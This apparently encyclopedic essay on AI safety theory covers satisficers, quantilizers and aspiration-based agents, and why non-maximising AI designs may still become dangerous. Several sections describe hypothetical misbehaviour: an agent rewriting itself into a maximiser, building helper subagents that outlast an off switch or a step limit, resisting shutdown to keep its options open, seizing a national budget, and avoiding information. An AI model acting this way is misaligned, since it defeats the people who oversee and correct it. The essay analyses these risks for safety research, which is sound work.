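Random choice avoids that pressure but can be surprisingly unreliable. An expectation satisficer that picks at random among the certain nine, the 90 per cent chance of ten and the 1 in 10^100 gamble gets at least nine paperclips only 63 per cent of the time. Its expected number is about 9.3, which still satisfies its rule. The result also depends on how someone lists the options. If the list has a million designs for a paperclip factory and one entry for bending wire, the agent will almost certainly build a factory. Quantilizers address this by drawing actions from a distribution that people already trust.

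How well the agent does can also depend more on the tie-breaking rule than on the threshold. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent sees two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses one. Picking at random gives an average of 1/2, and always picking the larger gives 2/3. A satisficer with a threshold of 1/2 could use either strategy.

A third suggestion, from the discussion of the 2011 post, is to take whichever option reaches the target fastest. One participant noted that the agent might then stop as soon as it judged that it had a 90 per cent chance of ten paperclips. Such an agent also maximises speed, which is dangerous because the quickest way to get nine paperclips may be to take them from someone else's desk.

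The search satisficer breaks ties between acceptable options by the order in which it considers them. It is well defined because anyone who knows its scores, its threshold and that order can work out exactly what it will choose, but its safety depends on the order.

In Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's own model, the rule includes a preference for the familiar. The agent faces several slot machines and scores each as n × (average payout − R), where n is the number of times it has tried the machine and R is its aspiration level. It plays the machine with the highest score. In their example, one machine has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and the other 0.6 over two. When R is 0.3, both are good enough, and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the machine it knows better even though the other has a higher average payout. When R is 0.7, neither is good enough, and the scores are −2.1 and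 −0.2, so it explores the less familiar machine.

The threshold can also remove the difference between satisficing and maximising. If R lies between the payout rates of the best and second-best machines, only the best one meets the threshold. If R is above both rates, the agent may never settle on a machine. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that exploration continues when the aspiration level is too high.

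### Several thresholds at once

People want more than one thing, and a reader of Armstrong's 2011 post suggested that an agent with several thresholds would behave better than one with a single target, since maximising one good could ruin its chances of securing enough of another. Armstrong replied that several thresholds reduce to one. If the agent needs U1 to reach N1 and U2 to reach N2, define

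U3 = min(U1 − N1, U2 − N2)

and require the expected value of U3 to be at least zero. U3 is the surplus, or shortfall, of whichever good is doing worse.

This is a stricter demand than two separate thresholds on expected utility. Suppose health and income each need to reach 9, and a plan depends on a coin toss. Heads gives people 20 units of health and no income, and tails gives them 20 units of income and no health. Each good averages 10, so the plan passes both thresholds separately. But one good is always 9 short, so U3 is −9 either way and the plan fails. People who need health and income together should prefer the stricter test. It still permits some gambles. For example, a plan with an even chance of providing 29 units of both goods or none of either passes, because the expected value of U3 is 5.5.

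The same reader also hoped that a long enough list of goods would help protect those left off it. Humans care about hundreds or thousands of things, many of which are correlated. The more of them an AI has to secure, the harder it should be, perhaps exponentially, to find a plan that meets every listed threshold while some unlisted good collapses. Armstrong thought it sensible to combine the goods but not to build a satisficer from the result.

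The hope is reasonable for goods that rise together. A population with good health, safe streets and free evenings will probably have friendships too, even if nobody lists them. But the hope fails when goods compete, as when enough housing, farmland and roads for everyone may leave less wild land. Each threshold added to the list then puts more pressure on whatever the list omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a maximiser reduces each unlisted feature to its minimum however long the list is. Each new threshold also rules out some plans that used to be acceptable, and eventually there may be none left.

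### Whether every coherent agent is a maximiser

Some critics doubt that a capable agent can exist without maximising something. Their argument begins with agents that have circular preferences. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps that for onion, then swaps back to mushroom, ending up with the same kind of slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, here keeping the slice, does strictly better.

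He argues that several related mathematical results indicate that an agent that avoids such self-defeating behaviour acts as if it were maximising expected utility. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if a very powerful AI makes no mistakes that people can detect, it will look to them like an expected-utility maximiser.

This is true of the capped, chance and band maximisers, but harmless. They do maximise expected utility, using a function that stops rising, or falls, beyond a certain point. Coherence also doesn't make an agent good or bad. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that a model could satisfy all the axioms while its probabilities and utility function were both terrible. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, reserves the word "satisficing" for someone who rejects the better option because the good enough one gives her what she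 really wants. That description fits the capped maximiser but not Simon's house seller, who stops to save effort even though they might like a higher price.

The objection has more force against the expectation satisficer. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, with $100 million to spend. Hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, his spending must be consistent with a single price per life; otherwise he could save more by reallocating money. But suppose Robert only has to save 100 lives. He can pay for the training and stop, or spend the whole budget on 100 transplants, and both meet his target. The second choice is wasteful, and patients he could have saved will die, but the argument for a single price doesn't rule it out, because that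 argument assumes he wants to save as many lives as possible.

Similarly, an expectation satisficer that expects 20 paperclips and needs nine might agree to trade away one for nothing, then another, until it had nine left. It would refuse the next trade, so other people could exploit it only down to its threshold. Its rule allows the loss of those eleven paperclips because it still has enough, but the loss would matter to anyone who wanted them.

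#### What the theorems assume

The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, applies to an agent that compares gambles. Its choices fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
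- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when whatever happens otherwise is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The expectation satisficer violates the independence axiom. It prefers ten paperclips to eight when only ten reaches its threshold. But if a coin toss first decides whether it gets any paperclips, the expected numbers fall to five and four, neither reaches the threshold, and it no longer prefers one to the other.

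People often break the same axiom. Most prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the person must also win a coin toss to get anything. Yudkowsky shows that someone with these preferences would pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble, and another penny after winning the toss to switch back.

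*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention exploitation. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument, concerns dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity. Getting from "avoids exploitation" to "maximises expected utility" therefore requires separate arguments for the axioms, like the pizza example. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. The 2023 essay replies that the arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness, and that the argument for completeness fails.

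An agent with incomplete preferences has gaps, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. For example, it might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If it were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would prefer the egg with the dollar. A trader could try to exploit the gap by swapping the album for the agent's egg and dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, leaving the agent a dollar poorer. The agent can prevent this by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Since it gave up the egg with the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The essay shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades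 are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

Even after long reflection, people may have such gaps in their preferences, for instance between a life in music and a life in medicine. An AI that serves their extrapolated preferences can avoid exploitation without inventing an exchange rate between the two.

#### Agents designed without a utility function

Armstrong's work on bands gives an example of an agent that no utility function over outcomes describes. Chance will remove one of three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent will then choose between the remaining two. It needs a plan with an expected value between 4 and 6. Eight plans fix a choice for every pair, but only two of them work, and both are circular. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5, and the other reverses every choice. The other six follow a consistent ranking and fall outside the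 range. The agent could also choose at random, or wait to see which action was removed and take the 5 whenever it is available.

Defenders of the objection can still find something the agent maximises. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even a creature's random twitching. The function can simply assign 1 to exactly what the creature does and 0 to everything else. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, John Wentworth called this misleading because it relies on a trivial notion of outcomes. If an agent has to spend resources such as money or energy, its trade-offs reveal real preferences. Shah's point was that coherence does not establish this without added assumptions about what the agent cares about.

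In the discussion of *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Jobst Heitzig, who designs aspiration-based agents, accepts that for any given program one can afterwards construct a function that it maximises. But he distinguishes behaving like a maximiser in this sense from choosing actions by searching for a maximum, and it is the search he considers dangerous. His agents look for a way of acting whose expected score falls anywhere within a set range, and they treat the score as a proxy, not as utility. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a related design that never combines its several measures into one value. Heitzig also sets the required chance of success well below 100 per cent, so that the agent does not start maximising its certainty.

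One critic replied that maximisation was a distraction because any highly competent agent whose goals differ from people's is dangerous. In the critic's view, a world that is 10 per cent paperclips and 90 per cent other things nobody wants is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig answered that people might survive an AI that turned a tenth of the world into paperclips, but not one that used all of it. He regards giving up optimisation as necessary for safety but does not claim it is sufficient.

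## Whether a self-improving satisficer stays a satisficer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a self-improving satisficer has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. He meant the expectation satisficer. With t for the threshold, the argument in steps is:

1. The agent accepts any act that brings the expected value of U up to t.
2. A maximiser of U always makes the decision with the highest expected value of U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So, for agents that are otherwise alike, E(U given a U-maximiser) ≥ E(U given a U-satisficer).
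3. If the satisficer has a strategy that would reach t, a maximiser in its place could follow that strategy or a better one. Becoming a maximiser therefore reaches t as well.
4. The strategy may be complicated, while an AI that can edit its own code may find it simple to turn itself into a maximiser.
5. Unless the designers have reliably ruled this out, people should assume that a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser.

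Armstrong's one exception to the second step is that other agents might punish maximisers for being maximisers. A reader similarly suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a capable maximiser would also allow for opposition, so this matters only if others can tell which kind of agent they are facing.

The inequality in the second step holds whatever the agent's goal is, but the first and third steps require an expectation satisficer. A capped maximiser would judge the change differently. If it could have its nine paperclips for certain, a U-maximiser in its place would give them up for a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, which the capped maximiser would regard as losing almost everything.

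The fourth step also depends on the agent breaking ties in favour of the easiest option. Becoming a maximiser is only one of many options that reach the threshold, and the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer it. The word "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore stronger than his general argument supports.

A satisficer can become a maximiser more easily than a maximiser can become a satisficer. A maximiser's choices never conflict with a satisficer's threshold, but a maximiser cannot accept everything that a satisficer accepts, as Armstrong notes in *Agents that don't become maximisers*. An AI that rewrites itself many times could therefore become a maximiser and never change back. If each rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of producing a maximiser, a hundred rewrites would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

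A reader of the 2011 post asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its threshold would change itself. Armstrong answered that an agent that could always reach its threshold by staying as it was would never get anything done. An agent has a reason to change itself when it is below its threshold and has to act.

Designers might try to prevent this by requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all times. One participant tried to design such an agent and failed. Once it reached the threshold, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off, since its expected utility cannot fall without new information. For example, an AI with this goal might get a country's clinics running and then stop reading the health records.

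### Sally and the game show

Another reader gave an example in which a satisficer has to change to reach its threshold. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss as a satisficer, she will take the nine paperclips, because nine is enough. So before the toss she expects 8.5 paperclips, below her target. A maximiser would wait for the ten, and so would expect nine. Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss because that is the only way to reach her target.

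| What Sally does if she wins | Paperclips if she loses | Paperclips if she wins | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first acceptable prize | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Picks one of the two prizes at random | 8 | 9.5 on average | 8.75 |
| Refuses nine and takes ten | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The example depends on Sally's target. No agent can expect more than nine paperclips in this game, so Sally has no slack, and any agent without slack has to choose as a maximiser would. If her target were 8.6, she would still fall short by taking the first acceptable prize, but she could fix this by resolving to refuse the nine at least one time in five. If her target were 8.5, she would not need to change.

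An agent that applies a threshold separately to each choice can fall short overall, which gives it a reason to change how it will choose later. If there is some slack, a small change is enough. Switching entirely to maximising would also be acceptable, though, and might be easier than working out the smallest sufficient change.

One critic objected that the example treats Sally as one kind of satisficer before the toss and another afterwards. A capped maximiser would behave differently. It counts ten paperclips as nine, so both possible plans are worth 8.5 and it has no reason to change.

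Sally would not have to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy before the show and keep to it, as agents do in updateless decision theory. Such an agent would decide at the start to refuse the nine, because no other strategy reaches its target, and would then act exactly as a maximiser does.

The satisficer would still differ from a maximiser in games where several strategies reach the target, because its tie-breaking rule could choose any of them. Armstrong added that an agent might not be able to work out every strategy in advance, and might then turn itself into a maximiser as a precaution.

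### Helpers that keep running

A satisficer can also leave its own code alone and build a maximiser to do the work. One reader of the 2011 post considered this the real problem, because building a machine that gathers as much of something as possible is often a simple and effective way to get enough of it. The satisficer may stop once it has enough, but the machine will continue unless someone has arranged for it to stop. Another reader pointed out that the helper could be dangerous without being a maximiser, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself would do great harm without planning anything.

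In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong explains why an AI's ability to build helpers undermines many safety measures. An off switch for the original AI achieves little once helpers are doing its work. An AI whose goal is to switch itself off has no reason to switch off its helpers too. If designers limit its computing steps, it can use a few of them to build a helper without that limit. An effort penalty on a satisficer would have the same gap if it counted the effort of building the helper but not the helper's later work.

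Designers also can't just forbid helpers, because nobody has a good definition of one. Armstrong asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand scraps of code that occasionally exchange messages. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it might be a slow computer. He writes in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) that an imperfect definition is an excuse to build a helper that falls just outside it. For example, he considers defining a helper as something that reacts to events and makes plans, but an AI could build one that avoided reacting in the way the definition specified.

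Armstrong has more hope for limits on an AI's total influence on the world, since these would include what it does through helpers. He thinks the most promising version is an AI that tries to leave no detectable trace, because any remaining helper would be a trace. That might suit an AI with one small task, but not one that has to keep a population healthy, since its effect on people's health would be a trace too.

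### Goals that give a reason to refuse

In a late comment on the 2011 post, one critic objected that Armstrong had described the satisficer badly. The critic compared Armstrong's model to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and lives under the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. Such a man would soon do so. On this view, contentment has to be part of what the agent wants, because an agent that can change itself will drop any restriction that isn't part of what it wants.

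The critic suggested two utility functions. In the first, utility rises with the expected number of paperclips up to nine and then stays flat, so the agent is indifferent to becoming a maximiser. In the second, utility is 1 if the expected number is between eight and eleven, and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would probably make far too many paperclips.

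Armstrong replied that both agents were already maximisers with bounded utility functions, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. But the two functions have different practical effects. An AI that is indifferent to becoming an unlimited maximiser might become one by accident or to save effort. If overshooting its target loses the AI utility, it will avoid doing so, and will also avoid building a helper that overshoots.

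The second idea, which Armstrong studied in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, is to keep expected utility within a band. He identifies two faults in ordinary satisficers, which can design successors that are not satisficers and in some situations prefer to become maximisers. An agent with a band will generally not turn itself into a U-maximiser, because that could raise its expected utility above the upper limit.

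Even this agent may rewrite itself. In Armstrong's example, chance removes one of three actions and the agent chooses between the other two. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 instead of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent still needs an expected value above 4 and below 6. If chance removes the 11, the agent can no longer succeed, because the best remaining action is worth only 4. Before that happens, it can commit to taking 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0, for an average of 5. It has to rewrite itself in advance because it would have no reason to take 0 over 4 when the time came.

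It may also avoid learning things. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, when watching a videotape would settle the claim. If its confidence is already in that range, it does best not to watch. If its confidence is 0.3, it might get an unreliable person to watch the tape and describe it vaguely, which might bring its confidence into the range. In the discussion of *Agents that don't become maximisers*, he called the design highly unstable and said it "isn't really any better" than a satisficer, because it can combine a maximising plan with deliberate inefficiency.

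### Armstrong's limited satisficers

Two years earlier, Armstrong had tried to specify the agent people usually imagine when they hear the word "satisficer", one that achieves its goal without changing much else. *Defining a limited satisficer* proposes that a satisficer for some goal u should barely help an agent that maximises u and barely resist one that minimises it. Other agents should gain little by changing its goal or trading with it, and its existence should reveal little about how the future will go. Armstrong also suggests a test in which designers give the AI imaginary powers of destruction that take no effort or resources to use, and see whether it uses them.

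A satisficer with these properties would not build a powerful maximiser of u, since that would be a very large amount of help. *Creating a satisficer* (2015) proposes a way to produce one, using two other AIs:

- The designer wants u to be high and v to be low, where v stands for anything else that someone might value. It does not yet know what u and v are. All it can do is design a satisficer, which then receives u as its goal.
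- The verifier wants v to be high and cares very slightly about u. It makes a single decision, which is whether to allow the satisficer.

The designer will not build a satisficer that would noticeably raise v, and the verifier will veto one that would noticeably lower v. Because the designer does not know v, it should produce a satisficer that has little effect on anything except u.

Jessica Taylor, the AI safety researcher who proposed quantilizers, raised two objections. The first was that the designer's list of possible goals might include nothing close to human values. A satisficer could then lobotomise everyone without changing the expected value of any goal v on the list. Armstrong replied that an agent pursuing almost any v would find the world easier to control if nobody could oppose it, so lobotomising everyone would have a large effect on v.

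Taylor's second objection was that the designer could set up a lottery among AIs, with the winner taking over the world. The winner might favour a given v or oppose it, and the designer could set the odds so that the expected value of almost every v stayed the same. Whichever AI won, its values would almost certainly be unlike people's. The lottery exploits the same weakness as the expectation satisficer's gambles, because an average can be acceptable even when every individual outcome is a disaster. Armstrong had suggested replacing the average over the different goals with something like a soft minimum, but the lottery could still pass a test based only on each goal's expected value.

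### Whether satisficers seek power

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a separate reason to worry about satisficers, even ones that never change their decision rule. He considered a satisficer that picks at random, with equal probability, from all the options whose expected utility reaches the threshold. He argued that such agents tend to seek power, meaning that they put themselves in positions from which they can bring about many different outcomes.

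In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli generalise the result using a property they call retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some swap of its settings, such as its utility function, turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If each setting that favours the first set yields n separate settings that favour the second, then at least n times as many settings favour the second.

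Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximiser chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10, and survival in the other four. Turner's satisficer gives these results:

| Threshold | Assignments that make death more likely | Assignments that make both equally likely | Assignments that make survival more likely |
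|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Pac-Man's chance of survival, averaged over the six assignments, is two in three at every threshold. Lowering the threshold does not weaken the tendency to survive, because survival gives access to two of the three outcomes. Survival is harmless in Pac-Man, but an AI that has to keep running to reach most outcomes might resist people who try to switch it off.

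An agent that picks outcomes at random behaves very differently from one that acts at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. The first driver soon crashes, while the second needs a working car, fuel and a clear road for almost any destination.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects treasure. DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not find its way out of the first room, so no reward could make it leave. A better algorithm can explore several rooms. If its designers reward a key in the first room more than a sword farther away, it stays in the first room. If they swap the rewards, it leaves to get the sword. They therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable and to produce systems that seek power under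 most rewards.

#### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build AIs that seek power over the world. The theorem covers only retargetable decision procedures, which excludes one that always chooses death. People may also want some AIs, such as a robot that makes maps, to preserve themselves. And rewards shape a system during training without necessarily becoming the goal it pursues.

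The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting itself. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an earlier theorem by Turner and others about agents that choose optimally, but he expects many of his criticisms to apply to its successors. He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. Swapping the two values turns this person into a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more swaps that favour crime, but it does not make this person any more likely to have become a criminal. The number of swaps that favour an action is therefore weak evidence of which values an upbringing, or a training process, will produce.

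His second example replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most utility functions favour going there. If they do, designers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated AI might value all those states about equally, and the number of states would then be a poor guide to what it will do.

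Thorstad's objection is strong against predictions about which utility function an AI will have, because developers do not assign utilities to outcomes at random. It is weaker against Turner's satisficer, which does choose at random among acceptable plans. Suppose that a hundred plans would give a country adequate health care, and ninety of them start with the AI taking control of the national budget. Even with the right utility function, this satisficer has a 90 per cent chance of taking control of the budget. Lowering the threshold might make more modest plans acceptable, but all ninety would remain acceptable too.

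### How trained systems acquire goals without a limit

Armstrong's argument is about an agent with an explicitly specified threshold. Current AIs get their goals from training, which can produce a goal with no stopping point even when the intended task had one.

Salib describes an AI whose developers rewarded it for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so another key was always useful. When the developers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although half were useless. Thorstad describes a similar agent that was trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible and caused deforestation in other environments. Neither agent had been trained in situations where it already had enough, so it had little reason to learn when to stop.

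Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations, and points out that many of the known examples involve very simple agents. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task if nobody asked it about the plan.

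Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favour persistence. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that doggedly pursuing an objective seems important for achieving anything hard. Some people give up at the first difficulty, but determined individuals and institutions solve humanity's big scientific and engineering problems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a mind could match humanity's large-scale achievements without some of this tenacity.

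An agent can be tenacious in reaching a goal and still stop when it gets there, as a mountaineer does at the summit. Training on difficult tasks with a clear end rewards persistence until the task is done, and developers could penalise any further work. Rewards for a running total, such as profit or the time users spend on a website, are more worrying because a system can always increase the total. A developer who wanted a satisficer would therefore need to train it in many situations where people already had enough, and reward it for leaving them alone.

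### Whether an AI would be afraid to change

Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to. If so, the change that Armstrong describes might not happen. In Salib's main example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient than bending them, and comes to value casting. The first AI now has a powerful competitor for the world's metal, so it would have done better not to build the successor.

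Salib also considers AIs that improve themselves without new training. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to maximise the amount of metal bent by the original, each copy is a rival. Faster hardware is less risky, but he thinks running much faster might still give an AI new priorities.

Changing the decision rule need not involve retraining that might change the program's values, or creating a second agent to compete with. Suppose a program stores its utility function in one place and its threshold in another. It could replace the instruction to accept anything above the threshold with an instruction to find the maximum, and leave the utility function as it was. The new version's expected utility, measured by that function, would be at least as high as the old version's, so an expectation satisficer would have no reason to reject the change.

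Salib's argument applies better to an AI built like current ones. He notes that the goals these systems learn are spread across billions of parameters, in a form nobody knows how to interpret fully. Such an AI has no single instruction to replace, so it would probably have to retrain itself to become a maximiser, and retraining might change its values. But developers face the same difficulty if they want to give it a threshold or check that it has one.

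His argument also gives an AI a reason not to build helpers, depending on how the AI weighs risk. Suppose a helper has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a million paperclips and will otherwise destroy its creator and make none. An expectation satisficer that needs nine paperclips would accept the helper, because the expected number is ten. A capped maximiser would value the helper at less than a ten-thousandth of a paperclip and refuse.

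AIs would have any such fear only until they learned to pass on their goals reliably. Salib expects this ability to emerge last, after the abilities to recognise the danger and to self-improve. An expectation satisficer with all three abilities could build a powerful maximiser of exactly its own utility function without expecting to lose anything.

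## Two designs that do not maximise: quantilizers and aspiration-based agents

An expectation satisficer may build a maximiser because it judges options only by their expected score. Two designs use further criteria. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also considers how likely a trusted source, such as a careful person, is to choose the same action. Jobst Heitzig's aspiration-based agents aim for a range of results and use separate safety criteria to decide how to get there.

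### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2015 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. It needs a utility function (in practice a proxy), a base distribution γ and a fraction q. The base distribution gives each action a probability, for instance how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

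Suppose an AI plans a health service, and its base distribution describes what experienced officials would do.

| Plan | How often officials choose it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the clinics as they are | 60% | 5 |
| Train more nurses | 30% | 6 |
| Reorganise appointments | 9.9% | 8 |
| Force people into treatment | 0.1% | 10 |

A maximiser always forces people into treatment. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 that chooses between the two acceptable plans with equal probability does so half the time. A quantilizer with q = 10% keeps the same two plans, but reorganises appointments 99% of the time and forces people into treatment 1% of the time. The quantilizer's expected score is 8.02, compared with 5.6 for the officials.

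If q is 1, the agent imitates the officials. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that chooses among the actions officials might conceivably take. At q = 1%, it already uses force one time in ten, and its expected score has risen only to 8.2.

### The limit on expected cost

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. If Q(a) is the probability that it takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

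Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing an action from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or writes it down.

If a disaster has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million and q is 1%, the quantilizer does so at most one time in ten thousand. The risk is that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If disastrous actions are no more common at the top than elsewhere, the risk stays at one in a million.

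Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected utility while respecting this limit for every possible cost. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. The probability of each action a is therefore capped at γ(a)/q. An agent gets the most expected utility by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* points out that agents which maximise a mixture of rewards lack this protection, because they also tend to settle on one fixed action, which may have unlimited hidden costs.

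A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. The chance that a given action is among them is at most 100 times its base probability, so the expected cost is again at most 100 times that of the base distribution. This is Armstrong's limited search through possible worlds, except that it samples from a trusted distribution instead of an arbitrary one.

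### Where the base distribution comes from

The limit is useful only if harmful plans are rare enough in the base distribution. If officials caused a disaster one time in 200, a quantilizer with q = 1% could cause one as often as half the time. MIRI gives the example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to adopt this plan, however well it scores, as long as the plan has a very low probability in the base distribution.

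An AI would probably have to learn its base distribution by observing people, and a learned imitation may be less safe than the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied KL regularisation, a related safeguard that developers used for all the leading language models of the time. It penalises the trained model for departing from a base policy that predicts text. The penalty depends on the average logarithm of how many times more likely the model makes each action than the base policy does.

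An average of this kind can permit a large rise in the probability of a single action. Suppose the base policy takes some disastrous action one time in a million. An agent that takes it one time in ten, and otherwise follows the base policy, has a penalty of about 1.06. A quantilizer with the same penalty has a q of about 35%. It takes the action at most about three times in a million, because it caps the probability of each action separately.

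But a quantilizer's cap rises if the imitation gives a disastrous action too high a probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted agent would do, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced AI. A predictor that has never seen the trusted agent in some strange situation must give some probability to many actions the agent would never take. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with such a penalty and found signs that the theory is relevant in practice, though current systems were too weak to show exactly the predicted failure. They suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which rules out an action if there is a real chance that the trusted agent would avoid it.

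### Unplanned benefits

The limit applies to harms and does not protect benefits that the utility function leaves out. Suppose the side effects of officials' ordinary decisions do 100 units of good and 99 units of harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 10% might do up to 990 units of harm on average. It might also lose all of the good, if the good side effects come only from plans ranked below the top 10 per cent.

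*When to use quantilization* separates the cases by which hidden effects can be very large:

- If actions can turn out far worse than their scores suggest but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.
- If they can turn out far better but only slightly worse, choosing the top-scoring action is reasonable.
- If they can turn out far better or far worse, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee.

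According to the essay, the last case applies to an AI that acts on its own across every kind of task, since even ordinary actions can have enormous consequences later. The essay describes limited tasks as more promising when doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people have shown the AI everything important, either through the utility function or by example. Serving a whole population's extrapolated preferences is not a limited task of that kind.

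### Many decisions in a row

Suppose an official takes each of three unusual steps 1 per cent of the time, independently, and the three together cause a disaster. The official then causes the disaster one time in a million. If each step scores highest when it comes up, a quantilizer with q = 1% takes all three every time. Over n separate decisions, the limit on its expected harm rises from 1/q to (1/q)^n times the official's, which here is a million.

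Taylor's own example is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the AI could use them to write the code of a dangerous AI.

Ranking complete plans instead of single steps keeps the limit at 1/q. But ten possible actions at each of 20 steps already give 10^20 plans, so Heitzig's group considers this unworkable in complicated environments. Theorists have extended quantilizers to long sequences of decisions with an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate steps. The share-trading example shows how that assumption can fail.

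*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilizing to agents that see false rewards. The agent's designers have to set its threshold in advance, and the paper leaves open whether the agent could adapt the threshold as it learns.

### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximiser

A quantilizer is partly protected against the change that Armstrong described. According to MIRI's summary, building a maximiser may be a bizarre action under the base distribution. If people would do it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% does it at most one time in ten thousand.

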